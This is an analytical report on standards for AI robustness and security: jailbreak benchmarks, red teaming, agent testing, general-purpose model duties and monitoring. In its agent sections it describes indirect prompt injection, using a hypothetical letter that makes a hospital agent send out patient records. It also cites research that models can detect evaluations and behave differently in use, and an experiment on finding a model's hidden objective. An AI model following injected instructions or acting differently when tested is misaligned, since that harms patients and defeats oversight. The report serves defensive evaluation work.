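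- *Data poisoning* includes tampering with data that a system retrieves during use. If an attacker plants a letter with hidden instructions in a hospital's document collection, this could count as data poisoning or as indirect prompt injection, which the draft treats in different clauses.
- *Cybersecurity* means resilience against "malicious third parties". A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot they are allowed to use is arguably not a third party, so a provider might claim that such jailbreaks fall outside the standard. The definition of direct prompt injection points the other way, because it refers simply to "an attacker".

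### ETSI EN 304 223: duties without numbers

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is already in force as a European standard, though not a harmonised one. Its scope explicitly includes generative AI. The table shows the provisions that matter most for attacks on generative models.

| Provision | Duty | Required or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Required |
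| 5.1.2-6 | Give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs | Required |
| 5.1.3-1 | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Required |
| 5.2.2-2 | Protect interfaces offered to outsiders, for example by limiting the access rate | Required |
| 5.2.5-1 | Test the system as part of a security assessment before release | Required |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Use independent security testers | Recommended |
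| 5.4.1-2 | Test again after a major update | Recommended |

None of the provisions sets a metric, a number of attack attempts or a threshold. A developer who tried ten known attacks and a developer who hired a specialist team for a month could both claim to have tested their systems.

Provision 5.1.2-2 is also impossible to meet if "withstand" means that no attack succeeds. Goel and colleagues quote a planned update to the ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary, which says that jailbreaks "cannot be prevented entirely". The provision needs to specify the highest attack success rate that still counts as withstanding an attack.

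The duty to limit permissions is easier to check. An inspector can list the permissions a system has on other systems and ask which function needs each one. A chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours does not need access to patient records.

### NIST's taxonomy and red teaming

The ETSI standard's principle on threats refers readers to the 2023 edition of NIST AI 100-2, which classifies and defines attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them. The standard doesn't require following it. A shared taxonomy can help testers state which attacks they tried, but it doesn't set an acceptable success rate for those attacks.

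A future technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, will give guidance on how to plan, carry out, document and report red-teaming assessments for all types of AI system, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. The project was registered in April 2025. ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI* explains that the planned specification for text generators, ISO/IEC 42119-8, will build on it.

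A red team can show that a system is able to fail by finding a single example. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the team may have lacked time or skill. Two teams that follow the same procedure can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system. To turn red teaming into a pass-or-fail test, a standard would have to specify the team's access, time and goals.

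The table separates documents that describe a process from those that define a measurement.

| Document | Process | Measurement of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Find threats, choose measures, test and document | Has a short clause on acceptance criteria |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Analyse threats, limit permissions and test | None |
| NIST AI 100-2 | None, since it is a taxonomy | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Plan, carry out and report red teaming | None in its scope |
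| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Assess robustness throughout the life cycle | Misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation |
| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark | Test before and during attack | Drop in the share of safe responses |

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 has a measurement, but for classifiers. Only the benchmark has one designed for generative models.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

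MLCommons, an industry and research association that develops AI benchmarks, released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Goel and colleagues describe how it works. The tester first gives a model 1,200 prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and privacy. An attack generator then rewrites each prompt with every attack on its list, and the tester gives the model the rewritten prompts. A language model judges whether each response is hazardous. The main result is the resilience gap:

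resilience gap = share of safe responses normally − share of safe responses under attack.

The benchmark has all five elements of a robustness test, including a threshold, which it expresses as five grades from Poor to Excellent. Goel and colleagues tested 39 text models with public weights and reported the results without naming them. All 39 models scored lower under attack. Twenty-nine fell by one grade, six fell by two, and four kept their grade. No model got a jailbreak grade above Good.

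The gap alone can mislead. A model that gives safe responses 60% of the time normally and 58% under attack has a gap of 2 points. One that falls from 99% to 90% has a gap of 9 points but is much safer. The benchmark therefore also reports both percentages, and a standard should set its threshold on the percentage under attack.

Averaging over attacks is a bigger problem. If nine of ten attacks never work and the tenth always does, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who knows the tenth attack succeeds every time. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker only needs to succeed once, and say that the grades do not assess risk.

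The grades are also relative. A model is graded Good if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe responses as a reference model. If MLCommons chose a safer reference, a model's grade could fall even if the model stayed the same. Relative grades are suitable for comparing products but not for setting a legal requirement, because a provider needs to know in advance what counts as a pass.

### When the judge is wrong

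Goel and colleagues checked the benchmark's judge on 921 items. It labeled 17.1% of the hazardous responses safe and 29.7% of the safe ones hazardous. They consider this accuracy too low for version 1.0, but argue that the judge is stable enough for the grading system to compensate.

But judge errors shrink the measured gap, as they do in tests with reworded prompts. If the true share of unsafe responses rises from 5% to 20% under attack, this judge would measure a gap of 8 points instead of 15.

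Comparison with a reference model doesn't remove the problem. If 20% of the reference model's responses under attack are unsafe, the judge flags 40.3% of all its responses. It would also flag 29.7% of the responses from a perfectly safe model. The ratio is 0.74, so the perfectly safe model gets a Good, because Very Good requires 0.5 or less. Judge errors may partly explain why no model scored higher.

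Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a perfectly safe model gives ten responses to a forbidden request and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that the judge flags at least one. A test that counts a request as successful after a single flagged response therefore needs people to check the flags.

The benchmark also includes a smaller test for models that read images and write text. Each prompt pairs an image with text that is dangerous only in combination, such as a photo of bleach with the question "Should I drink this?". Goel and colleagues tested five models this way. The judge made fewer errors on the unaltered prompts, where it passed 5.5% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 9.0% of safe ones as unsafe. The benchmark excludes image generators because it evaluates only text responses.

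MLCommons planned version 1.0 for early 2026, but its website still lists version 0.5 as a draft release. In February it published a methodology instead, which MLCommons (2026) describes as "not a Benchmark release". In it, Maple and colleagues recommend choosing attacks systematically and reporting results for each kind of attack, which would avoid the problem with averages. But they leave out attacks spread over several messages, which matter most for long conversations, and indirect prompt injection, which matters most for agents.

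### Measuring the attacker's effort

Another way to compare defences is by the cost of breaking them. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI launched a ranking based on this cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The tests estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

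The cost of breaking a defence is a natural basis for a threshold because it can be compared with what the attacker would gain. A defence that costs 5,000 euros to break may be enough to protect a 20-euro discount, but not a database of patient records. But the cost can fall suddenly if someone publishes a working attack, so a provider would have to update the estimate regularly.

Security certification uses a similar concept, attack potential, to rate the effort an attack requires, including time, expertise and equipment. A committee paper by ISO/IEC (2026) lists project 25959, on applying attack potential to technology based on deep learning. If the project succeeds, standards could specify an attacker's strength in a common way. However, its title covers only deep learning, which suggests that decision trees would again be left out.

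### Why agents need a different test

An attack on an agent can affect its actions as well as the text it produces. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to read incoming letters, book appointments and update patient records. Someone could put an instruction in a letter to try to make the agent send a patient's record to an outside address. The doctor using the agent has done nothing wrong and may never see the instruction.

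Such an attack can succeed even when the agent completes its ordinary task. The agent might book the right appointment and also send the record, so a test has to check for forbidden actions separately. This check is easier than judging text in one respect, because a log records whether an email left the hospital and no language model has to interpret it.

Reachability (whether an agent can ever bring about a certain state) is the property in the ISO/IEC 24029 series that fits here. Formal proofs are not feasible for full-size language models, so only the statistical version in the draft of Part 3 is left. ISO/IEC recommend it only when the "dimensionality of output space is small enough" and the tester can try enough sequences of actions to cover the possibilities.

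This effectively excludes agents based on language models. Even an agent with 10 possible actions at each step has 10^20 possible sequences of 20 steps. A language model usually writes its commands as text, and with 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10^47 possible commands of just 10 tokens.

For accidental failures, the restriction seems too strict. If the agent takes no forbidden action in 300 tasks drawn at random from the hospital's normal work, the usual upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate applies, however many sequences are possible. But attackers don't choose tasks at random, and the draft is right that a sample can miss a rare sequence that leads to the forbidden state, especially when the surroundings also respond unpredictably.

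### Twenty steps at 99%

Long tasks also magnify small failure rates. If an agent has a 99% chance of completing each step correctly and failures are independent, it has about an 82% chance of completing a 20-step task correctly (0.99^20). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

Failures at different steps may be linked. If the same 1% of tasks go wrong at every step, 99% of tasks still succeed. An agent may also notice an error and correct it. A standard should therefore require tests of complete tasks, because multiplying the success rates of single steps can overestimate or underestimate how often the whole task succeeds.

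The risk of a successful attack depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of steps. Suppose the hospital's agent reads 500 letters a day, one letter in 1,000 contains a malicious instruction, and 2% of these instructions work. The hospital would then have three or four successful attacks a year. An agent that also reads web pages or emails gives attackers more opportunities, even if the model is the same.

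This is why ETSI's requirement to limit permissions matters for agents. If the agent has no way to send records outside the hospital, a malicious letter can't make it do so, whatever the model's attack success rate. The tester then has to check both the model and the access controls, which are ordinary software.

### Standards for agents

Two projects deal specifically with agents. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes one of them, the organization's working group for a "new agentic reliability evaluation standard". The group's plans include design principles and demonstrations.

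The other is AIUC-1, which Goel and colleagues describe as an emerging standard for AI agents. It covers safety, security, reliability, accountability and effects on society, and requires ongoing technical tests, red teaming and an incident response plan. Goel and colleagues suggest organisations could use records from the jailbreak benchmark as evidence under AIUC-1. These records would help with documentation, but resistance to jailbreaks in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent handles a malicious letter.

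### A specification for attacks

A standard for attacks on generative models and agents must describe the attacker as precisely as it describes the domain. It must also test whether the model still handles ordinary requests usefully, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. The table gives two examples with illustrative numbers.

| Element | Chatbot for a hospital's patients | Agent that handles a hospital's letters |
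|---|---|---|
| Domain | Questions in English about appointments and treatment | Letters in English, with access to the calendar and patient records |
| Attacker | Independent testers who know the defences but don't have the weights, and can adapt after each attempt | The same testers, who control only the text of incoming letters |
| Attempts | Up to 100 for each forbidden goal, including conversations of up to 20 messages | Up to 100 letters for each forbidden goal |
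| Robustness property | The chatbot never reveals another patient's data or recommends a dangerous dose | The agent never sends out a record or changes one without permission |
| Measurement | Share of 300 forbidden goals that the testers reach at least once, and success on ordinary questions | Share of 300 forbidden goals that the testers reach at least once, and success on complete ordinary tasks |
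| Judge | Language model, with people checking all flagged responses and a sample of the rest | Automatic check of the log of actions |
| Threshold | With 95% confidence, testers reach less than 1% of goals, and the defences lower ordinary success by less than 2 points | The same |

The system passes the first part of the threshold only if the testers reach none of the 300 goals, because a single success raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. A provider that wants to allow for one success would need about 475 goals.

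The amount of human checking depends largely on how accurate the judge is. The chatbot test can produce 30,000 responses. If the judge wrongly flagged safe responses as often as the one in the MLCommons benchmark, people would have to check about 8,900 false alarms. At a rate of 1%, they would have to check about 300.

The 95% confidence applies only to the goals and attackers in the test, so a more skilled attacker may still succeed. The standard should therefore require a new test when the model, its defences or its permissions change, and when a new kind of attack becomes known.

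## General-purpose models without a fixed purpose

The tests of the hospital's chatbot and letter-handling agent both began by defining a domain, such as letters in English. The company that developed the language model behind them can't define one, because its customers use the model to summarise contracts, fix code, translate recipes and sort patients, and some will find uses the company never considered.

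Without a domain, the other elements of a robustness test are also hard to specify. A missing comma is a trivial perturbation in a letter but can break a computer program. A reworded question about a dose should get the same answer, while a reworded request for a poem can get a different poem. A 3-point drop in success rate may be acceptable for drafting emails but not for deciding which patient sees a doctor first. A tester also cannot draw a random sample from an undefined set of inputs, so a confidence interval based on 10,000 prompts holds only for prompts of the same kind.

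### No robustness requirement for the model itself

Article 15 of the AI Act avoids this problem because it applies to high-risk systems, which have an intended purpose. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. All providers of these models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations).

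*Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires providers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools", including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent of Article 15's robustness requirement among these duties. The provider has to protect its model against attackers, but the model doesn't have to cope with noisy data or distribution shift. The researchers suggest politics may explain the omission, because the first draft of the Act did not address general-purpose models at all.

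The lack of a fixed domain also affects the cybersecurity duty. Systems need an "appropriate" level of protection, while models need an "adequate" one. Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" means only a minimum, since a model's many uses make its specific risks hard to identify. But the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions each use one word for both terms, which suggests that the required level is the same.

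### What the Code of Practice requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Article 55 duties in more detail. The Code is voluntary, and the chapter's commitments apply only to models with systemic risk. The table shows the provisions closest to robustness.

| Provision | Subject | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 5.1 | Safety mitigations, such as filters and refusals | Make them "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" |
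| Appendix 3.3 | The same mitigations | Test how well they work, including under attack |
| Appendix 1.3.2 | The model's tendencies | Consider "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of systemic risk |
| Appendix 3.1 | The provider's evaluations | Make the results valid and reproducible, for example by repeating tests under different conditions |
| Measure 7.6 | Changes to the model | Update the report to the AI Office if a change undermines the case that the risks are acceptable |

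The Code therefore requires a model's safeguards to be robust, but not its performance. For example, a filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent has to withstand jailbreaks, but the Code sets no robustness requirement for the model's ability to read a misspelt medical note.

The entry on performance reliability could in principle close this gap, because providers also have to consider risks to public health and risks of major accidents. But a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk of misreading a typo is hardly specific to such capabilities, since much weaker models misread typos too.

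Under the Code, a new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks. This rule makes sense for abilities that could help someone build a weapon. A robustness test looks for the opposite problem, a drop in scores, which is what a hospital needs to know about.

The reports on changes also go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Providers publish a summary only when doing so helps assess or reduce systemic risk. A company that builds on the model may therefore not hear about an update that makes its product worse.

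### No standard in preparation

Harmonised standards could cover these duties. *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models. But the Commission's current request for standards concerns high-risk systems, and so does the European committee's work, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).

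*EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission was delaying standards for general-purpose models so that it could first test the Code in practice. Companies might therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030. There is no public sign that the Commission has since requested such a standard. Article 55 thus refers to standardised protocols that no harmonised standard defines.

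The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. But the AI Office can enforce only existing duties, which do not include robustness to ordinary variation.

### A triage tool built on another company's model

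Suppose a small software firm sells hospitals a tool that reads a nurse's note on each arriving patient and marks the patient as "urgent" or "can wait". The tool sends the note to a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange requests and answers. Annex III of the AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so the firm has to meet Article 15 as the provider of the system, but the company that runs the model does not.

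Unlike the model, the tool has a domain, which is English notes of up to 300 words on adult patients. The firm must show that the tool can handle errors and faults in that domain, such as typos, unusual abbreviations or a missing blood pressure reading. The firm also needs a plan for when the API fails, such as having a nurse assess every patient.

The firm can run these tests without help from the model's provider. It can send each note several times, with and without typos, and count how many urgent patients the tool misses. But it cannot find out everything it needs to know:

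- *Training data.* If the provider trained the model on the published case notes that the firm uses as a test, the results will look too good.
- *Weights.* Without them, the firm can't run attacks that use the model's slopes. It also can't keep a copy of the version it tested.
- *Silent updates.* The provider can change the model, its filters or the precision of its arithmetic while the API keeps the same name. Because answers also vary by chance, the firm may not notice.
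- *Failures elsewhere.* Another customer may have reported that the model sometimes reads "no chest pain" as "chest pain".

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

The model's provider lacks information too. It doesn't know how customers use its model unless they tell it, and only the hospital learns what happened to the patients.

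### What Article 25 obliges the provider to share

Article 25(4) is meant to solve this by requiring the firm and its supplier to sign a contract specifying the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to "fully comply" with the Act. This requirement also applies to open-source general-purpose models, although the Act exempts other free and open-source components.

A different rule applies if the firm takes a finished general-purpose chatbot and turns it into a triage tool. The firm then becomes the provider of the new high-risk system, and the chatbot's original provider has to cooperate. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more concrete. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, cooperation includes, where relevant:

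- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Paragraph 4, which covers the API case, has no such list and does not expressly mention robustness results or notice of updates, so the firm has to negotiate. A large model company may offer every customer the same contract, and a small firm has little power to change it. The AI Office can publish voluntary contract terms, which would help. The provision on these terms mentions tools, services, components and processes but not models, although access through an API is arguably a service.

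Trade secrets are another likely obstacle. Paragraph 5 protects them under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, while the Commission's summary says the protection applies throughout. A supplier will probably refuse to hand over its training data, but it could answer a narrower question, such as whether the data included a particular set of published case notes.

Article 53 separately requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for firms that build on them. The triage firm won't learn from a general description of limitations how many urgent patients the model will miss when a note contains typos.

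### Test the model or only the finished system?

Some evidence suggests that regulators should look only at finished systems, because robustness depends on how people use a model. Paul and Nandy's financial advice chatbot made up more information after its document collection changed, although the model stayed the same. No test of the model alone would have found this. A system can also be more robust than its model. For example, the triage tool could query the model three times and refer the patient to a nurse whenever the answers differ.

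Article 15 follows this approach. CSET similarly holds that regulators should decide which aspects of reliability matter for each use, and Bisconti and Galisai propose leaving thresholds to sector standards. Neither position is an objection to testing models as such.

The case for model-level evidence is that downstream firms cannot produce all the evidence themselves. Nolte and colleagues come closest to this position. They read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, including the model, and point to research showing that accidental changes matter for general-purpose models too. The repeated runs and reworded prompts that the Princeton researchers recommended to NIST would also produce model-level evidence. Some researchers cited by Rao and colleagues go further and consider access to a model's internals necessary for rigorous evaluation.

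Cost is another argument for this side. If 500 firms build on one model, each would otherwise have to repeat the same basic tests of how it handles typos and rewordings.

The two positions conflict only if both kinds of test must end in a pass or fail. A model without a fixed purpose can't sensibly pass or fail, because the acceptable number of errors depends on the harm those errors do. But its provider can measure how performance changes and publish the results, and the triage firm can then set its own threshold for the finished tool.

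### How well general benchmarks predict robustness

Published results would be most useful if robustness on a general benchmark predicted robustness in triage, but the evidence is discouraging. In the rewording experiments by Rabanser and colleagues and by Faghih and colleagues, the same model could be robust on one benchmark and much less so on another. GPT-4.1, for example, was about four times as inconsistent on factual questions as on harder mathematics.

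These studies compare benchmarks with each other, not with a tool's performance in a working hospital. Rao and colleagues report that even rigorous tests do not always predict how models perform in real use. They add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, and so may behave differently in use.

A general score is therefore better for ruling a model out than for approving it. If a model often misreads short notes with typos, the triage firm can look for another one before paying for its own tests, but it still needs to run those tests on a model that scores well.

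### When the model changes

Rabanser and colleagues found a modest average gain in robustness in newer models, but a firm can't infer from that average what an update will do to its own tool. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops named vendors' rapid releases as an obstacle to monitoring, though this testimony doesn't measure how much behaviour changes.

An update can make a tool more accurate but also more dangerous. Suppose the triage firm runs the old and new versions of the model on the same 2,000 past notes, for which doctors have agreed on the right answers.

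| Patients | Old version right | New version right | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 urgent | 190 | 180 | 14 | 4 |
| 1,800 others | 1,690 | 1,710 | 36 | 56 |
| All 2,000 | 1,880 | 1,890 | 50 | 60 |

Overall accuracy rises from 94% to 94.5%, but the margin of error is about 1 point, so there may be no real improvement. The share of urgent patients the tool finds falls from 95% to 90%. That loss is very probably real, since the margin there is about 4 points.

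This comparison is called a **regression test** because it checks for things that used to work and no longer do. The firm should also run the old version twice to measure how much the results vary by chance.

The example also supports the case for model-level evidence. If the loss were only 2 points, a firm with 200 urgent notes would probably miss it. Pooling results from 25 such firms would reduce the margin of error to about 0.8 points, and the model's provider is best placed to collect those results.

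### Monitoring after release: NIST AI 800-4

NIST AI 800-4, published by Rao and colleagues in March 2026, covers monitoring after release. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories. Robustness to ordinary variation belongs mainly under "functionality", which concerns whether a system continues to work as intended.

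Several of the problems it describes would affect the triage firm:

- The right answer often arrives late or not at all.
- There is no agreed way to set a performance baseline, or the size of deviation that should trigger a review.
- Metrics differ from one use to the next, which makes it hard to build common monitoring tools.
- Logs can contain personal data, so the firm may not be allowed to send failed cases to the model's provider.

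Even without correct answers, the firm can track the share of patients the tool marks urgent. If the notes in the table are typical, the update lowers this share from 15% to 13.5%. In a hospital with 300 arrivals a day, chance moves the daily share by about 2 points, so the drop would take about eight days to reach two standard errors. By then, the updated tool would have missed about 12 more urgent patients than the old version would have.

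Even then, the cause would be unclear. Two-thirds of the fall comes from fewer false alarms, which is an improvement, and a quiet week in the emergency department could cause the same fall. The firm would learn more by sending the same set of notes every night and checking whether the answers vary more than usual. This can detect many silent updates before they affect many patients.

NIST AI 800-4 documents such problems but sets no requirements. A standard could start from its list and specify who has to solve each problem.

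### A specification for general-purpose models

General-purpose models have no single domain, so a standard could define many smaller ones instead. The model's provider would publish a robustness profile with a separate entry for each task family, a group of tasks with similar inputs and outputs. The table shows one entry, with illustrative numbers.

| Element | Entry for sorting short professional notes |
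|---|---|
| Domain | Medical, legal and customer service notes of up to 500 words, in ten named languages |
| Perturbation | Five checked rewordings of the instruction, typos in 2% of words, common abbreviations and one missing detail |
| Repetition | Five answers for each version, including the original |
| Robustness property | The note goes into the right category as often as before |
| Measurement | Drop in the share of right answers, with a 95% confidence interval, for each subject and language |
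| Threshold | None, because the provider of each finished system sets its own |

The profile should not combine the entries into one score, because an average could hide a large drop in one task family.

Uses that fit no task family would remain uncovered, and the profile should say so. A firm with such a use would have to rely entirely on its own tests.

The standard should also require providers to notify customers of any change to the model, its filters or its numerical precision. For example, a provider could announce changes 30 days ahead and keep the old version available for another 90. It would release urgent security fixes at once and tell customers the same day.

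At each update, the provider would repeat the tests in the profile, and the triage firm would run its regression test. The firm could switch to the updated model only if the 95% confidence interval for the drop in the share of urgent patients found had an upper end below, say, 2 percentage points. The update in the table would fail, since its upper end is about 9 points. With only 200 urgent notes, many harmless updates would also fail, so the firm would need to collect more urgent notes.

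| Stage | Model provider | Triage firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Publishes the profile and checks whether test notes were in the training data | Tests the finished tool against its own thresholds | Supplies typical notes |
| At an update | Gives notice, repeats the profile tests and keeps the old version available | Runs the regression test before switching | Receives the results |
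| In use | Passes on failures that other customers report | Sends the fixed notes every night and investigates changes | Reports urgent patients whom the tool missed |

The Code of Practice doesn't divide duties this way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's commitment on responsibility, which concerns who manages systemic risk within the model's provider. The AI Office could include the profile and the notice period in its voluntary terms for Article 25 contracts without waiting for a harmonised standard. A firm whose supplier refuses to give notice can still test every night, but the firm may have to switch the tool off when a test fails if the old version is no longer available.

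## One general standard or many specific ones

A committee could put the tests for loan models, customer groups, generated text and agents into one document or into many. Standards bodies call a document that covers all AI systems in every sector a horizontal standard, and one for a single sector, task or technology a vertical standard. How much to leave to each is disputed, and European standards bodies will have to decide this for their robustness standard.

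### The case for a few general standards

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, favours general rules. In its 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, seven experts expect a few standards to contain the main requirements for all high-risk systems and to refer readers elsewhere for details on particular kinds of system. Their views are not necessarily the Commission's.

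The brief warns that too many requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if they are abstract. But it also says the requirements must be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", because a document that contains only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity. For robustness, the brief questions whether a standard could list every technique or prescribe how to measure every system. It recommends that the standard set criteria for choosing measures and define test conditions, so that providers can work out suitable metrics.

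Tamponi and colleagues call this combination of generic and context-sensitive rules "a hardly feasible ambition". They describe the JRC as accepting sector rules only when strictly necessary. That is a little unfair, because the JRC wrote "when necessary" in its brief and also accepts rules for types of system, such as computer vision. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how often specific rules are needed.

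A rule can be both general and clear. For example, a standard could require every provider to set the largest acceptable drop in performance based on the harm it would cause, and pass a system only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the measured drop is below that limit. Inspectors could apply this rule to both an X-ray classifier and a loan model. But each provider would still choose which perturbations to test.

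A general list of checks can cover very different models, but it leaves gaps. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks for any technology. For robustness and safety, it lists five tests (extreme loads, data drift, deliberately injected faults, red teaming and calibration) and two controls (backup components and handover to a person). An auditor could use most of these for either a decision tree or a chatbot. However, the list doesn't specify how much drift a system must withstand, and calibration doesn't apply to k-means, which produces no confidence scores for its groups. The researchers describe the mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

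### Two medical classifiers

Tamponi and colleagues argue that the relevant perturbations depend on three things:

- *Use case.* Deliberate attacks matter for a self-driving car but not necessarily for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus.
- *Data.* Images suffer from blur and weather, while text suffers from typos and changes of style.
- *Model.* Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside a network during training, improves accuracy but makes some networks easier to attack.

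Their main illustration is the pair of medical studies on kidney cancer and tuberculosis.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stained tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Convolutional network | ResNet | Inception V3 |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | Shenzhen hospital, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | Other images from Shenzhen, and a US collection |
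| Perturbation | Six attacks at three strengths | Change of population |
| Measurement | AUROC before and after, and attack success rate | AUROC before and after |

The kidney researchers also retrained their network to resist attacks and used 450 image tiles to measure how often attacks caused misclassification. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that small differences in assumptions, such as where a hospital will use the system, lead to very different evaluations.

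The comparison supports a weaker conclusion. The researchers chose which danger to study in each system, but each system could face both. Someone could manipulate a chest X-ray, and the kidney classifier's training and test images already came from different institutions. Under Nolte and colleagues' reading of the AI Act, the attacks on the kidney classifier would fall under cybersecurity, not robustness. A single standard for medical images could require both tests and specify when a provider may leave one out. Both models are supervised neural networks, so the comparison can't show how to test any of the model types that Tamponi and colleagues consider uncovered.

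### The layered proposal

Tamponi and colleagues would keep the horizontal standards and add more specific material in layers:

1. *Shared principles.* The horizontal standard defines terms, general practice and the minimum evidence. It also contains "contextual hooks", places where a more specific document takes over.
2. *Domain standards.* Each field, such as health care or education, gets a standard that turns the legal duties into measurable criteria.
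3. *A taxonomy of perturbations.* For each domain, a list sorts possible perturbations by use case, data and model, with their causes and remedies. For chest X-rays, it might include older patients, a new scanner and less precise arithmetic. Providers consult it at every stage of development.
4. *A repository of methods.* CEN, CENELEC and ETSI maintain a collection that links each risk to accepted tests and their limitations. Providers can report their experience and propose new methods between official updates.
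5. *Benchmarks and sandboxes.* The repository shows which benchmarks suit which task. Because benchmarks can miss changes in real data, it also covers regulatory sandboxes, in which national authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions.

The AI Act requires countries to set up general sandboxes, but Tamponi and colleagues also want specialised ones, especially for high-risk systems. For example, a sandbox for hospitals could supply X-rays from several scanners, which a bank would not need.

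### Who maintains the repository, and does it count?

The European standards organisations have already missed several deadlines for the AI Act, and a repository would give them permanent extra work. Tamponi and colleagues don't say who would pay for the repository. They also describe the OECD's similar catalogue of tools and metrics as out of date, and the same could happen to the repository.

Providers could help by submitting methods, but they have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass. An independent laboratory should therefore reproduce each result before the method enters the repository. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers supply the software environment for their tests so that others can easily rerun them.

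The legal status of the entries is a harder problem. The Commission checks a standard before citing it, so it can't have checked methods added afterwards. Tamponi and colleagues accept that providers' contributions would be "only informative", so using a new method would give a provider no presumption of conformity, however good the method was.

The horizontal standard could give the entries some indirect weight by requiring providers to consider every entry for their domain and record why they rejected any. An inspector can check such a record, but it would show only that the provider had considered the right tests, not that its system had passed them.

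### Cost, fragmentation and ageing tests

A small firm that sells a triage tool might have to follow a general robustness standard, a health standard, a document on language models and cybersecurity rules. Tamponi and colleagues reply that specific instructions take less work to interpret. This is plausible, since a firm with only abstract requirements has to identify the relevant perturbations and design its own tests.

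Instructions don't make the tests cheaper, though. Bisconti and Galisai warn that repeating a full evaluation after every change can be prohibitively expensive. They want standards to distinguish between what a provider monitors continuously, what it tests periodically and which changes require a formal reassessment.

Separate domain standards could also contradict each other. Tamponi and colleagues think this won't happen if all of them build on the same horizontal standard, but several industries have started writing guidance without one. The European space standards body ECSS (2024) has a machine learning handbook that deals with robustness to input variation, and shipping has Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025).

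Bisconti and Galisai's version of the layered approach would limit the damage by keeping the tests the same and varying only the targets. They also warn that if authorities divide the work, a medical regulator and a digital regulator might each assume that the other checks robustness.

Some tests also become outdated faster than others. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, far faster than a committee can revise a standard. Rotating an X-ray by 5 degrees will be the same test in ten years, but a list of known jailbreaks becomes less useful as soon as developers train their models against it. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want collections of simulated threats to be updated regularly.

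If a test is updated, a system that passed in March could fail in June without having changed. Each version of the test therefore needs a date, and providers need a transition period before a new version becomes compulsory, except when it covers a serious new attack.

### Which kinds of learning aviation admits

Aviation has gone further than most sectors in stating which kinds of learning it will accept. Article 108 of the AI Act ties aviation law to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing the rules. A joint committee of the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE is drafting a technical standard, ED-324/ARP6983. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), experts expect EASA to recognise this standard as a way of complying with the future rules.

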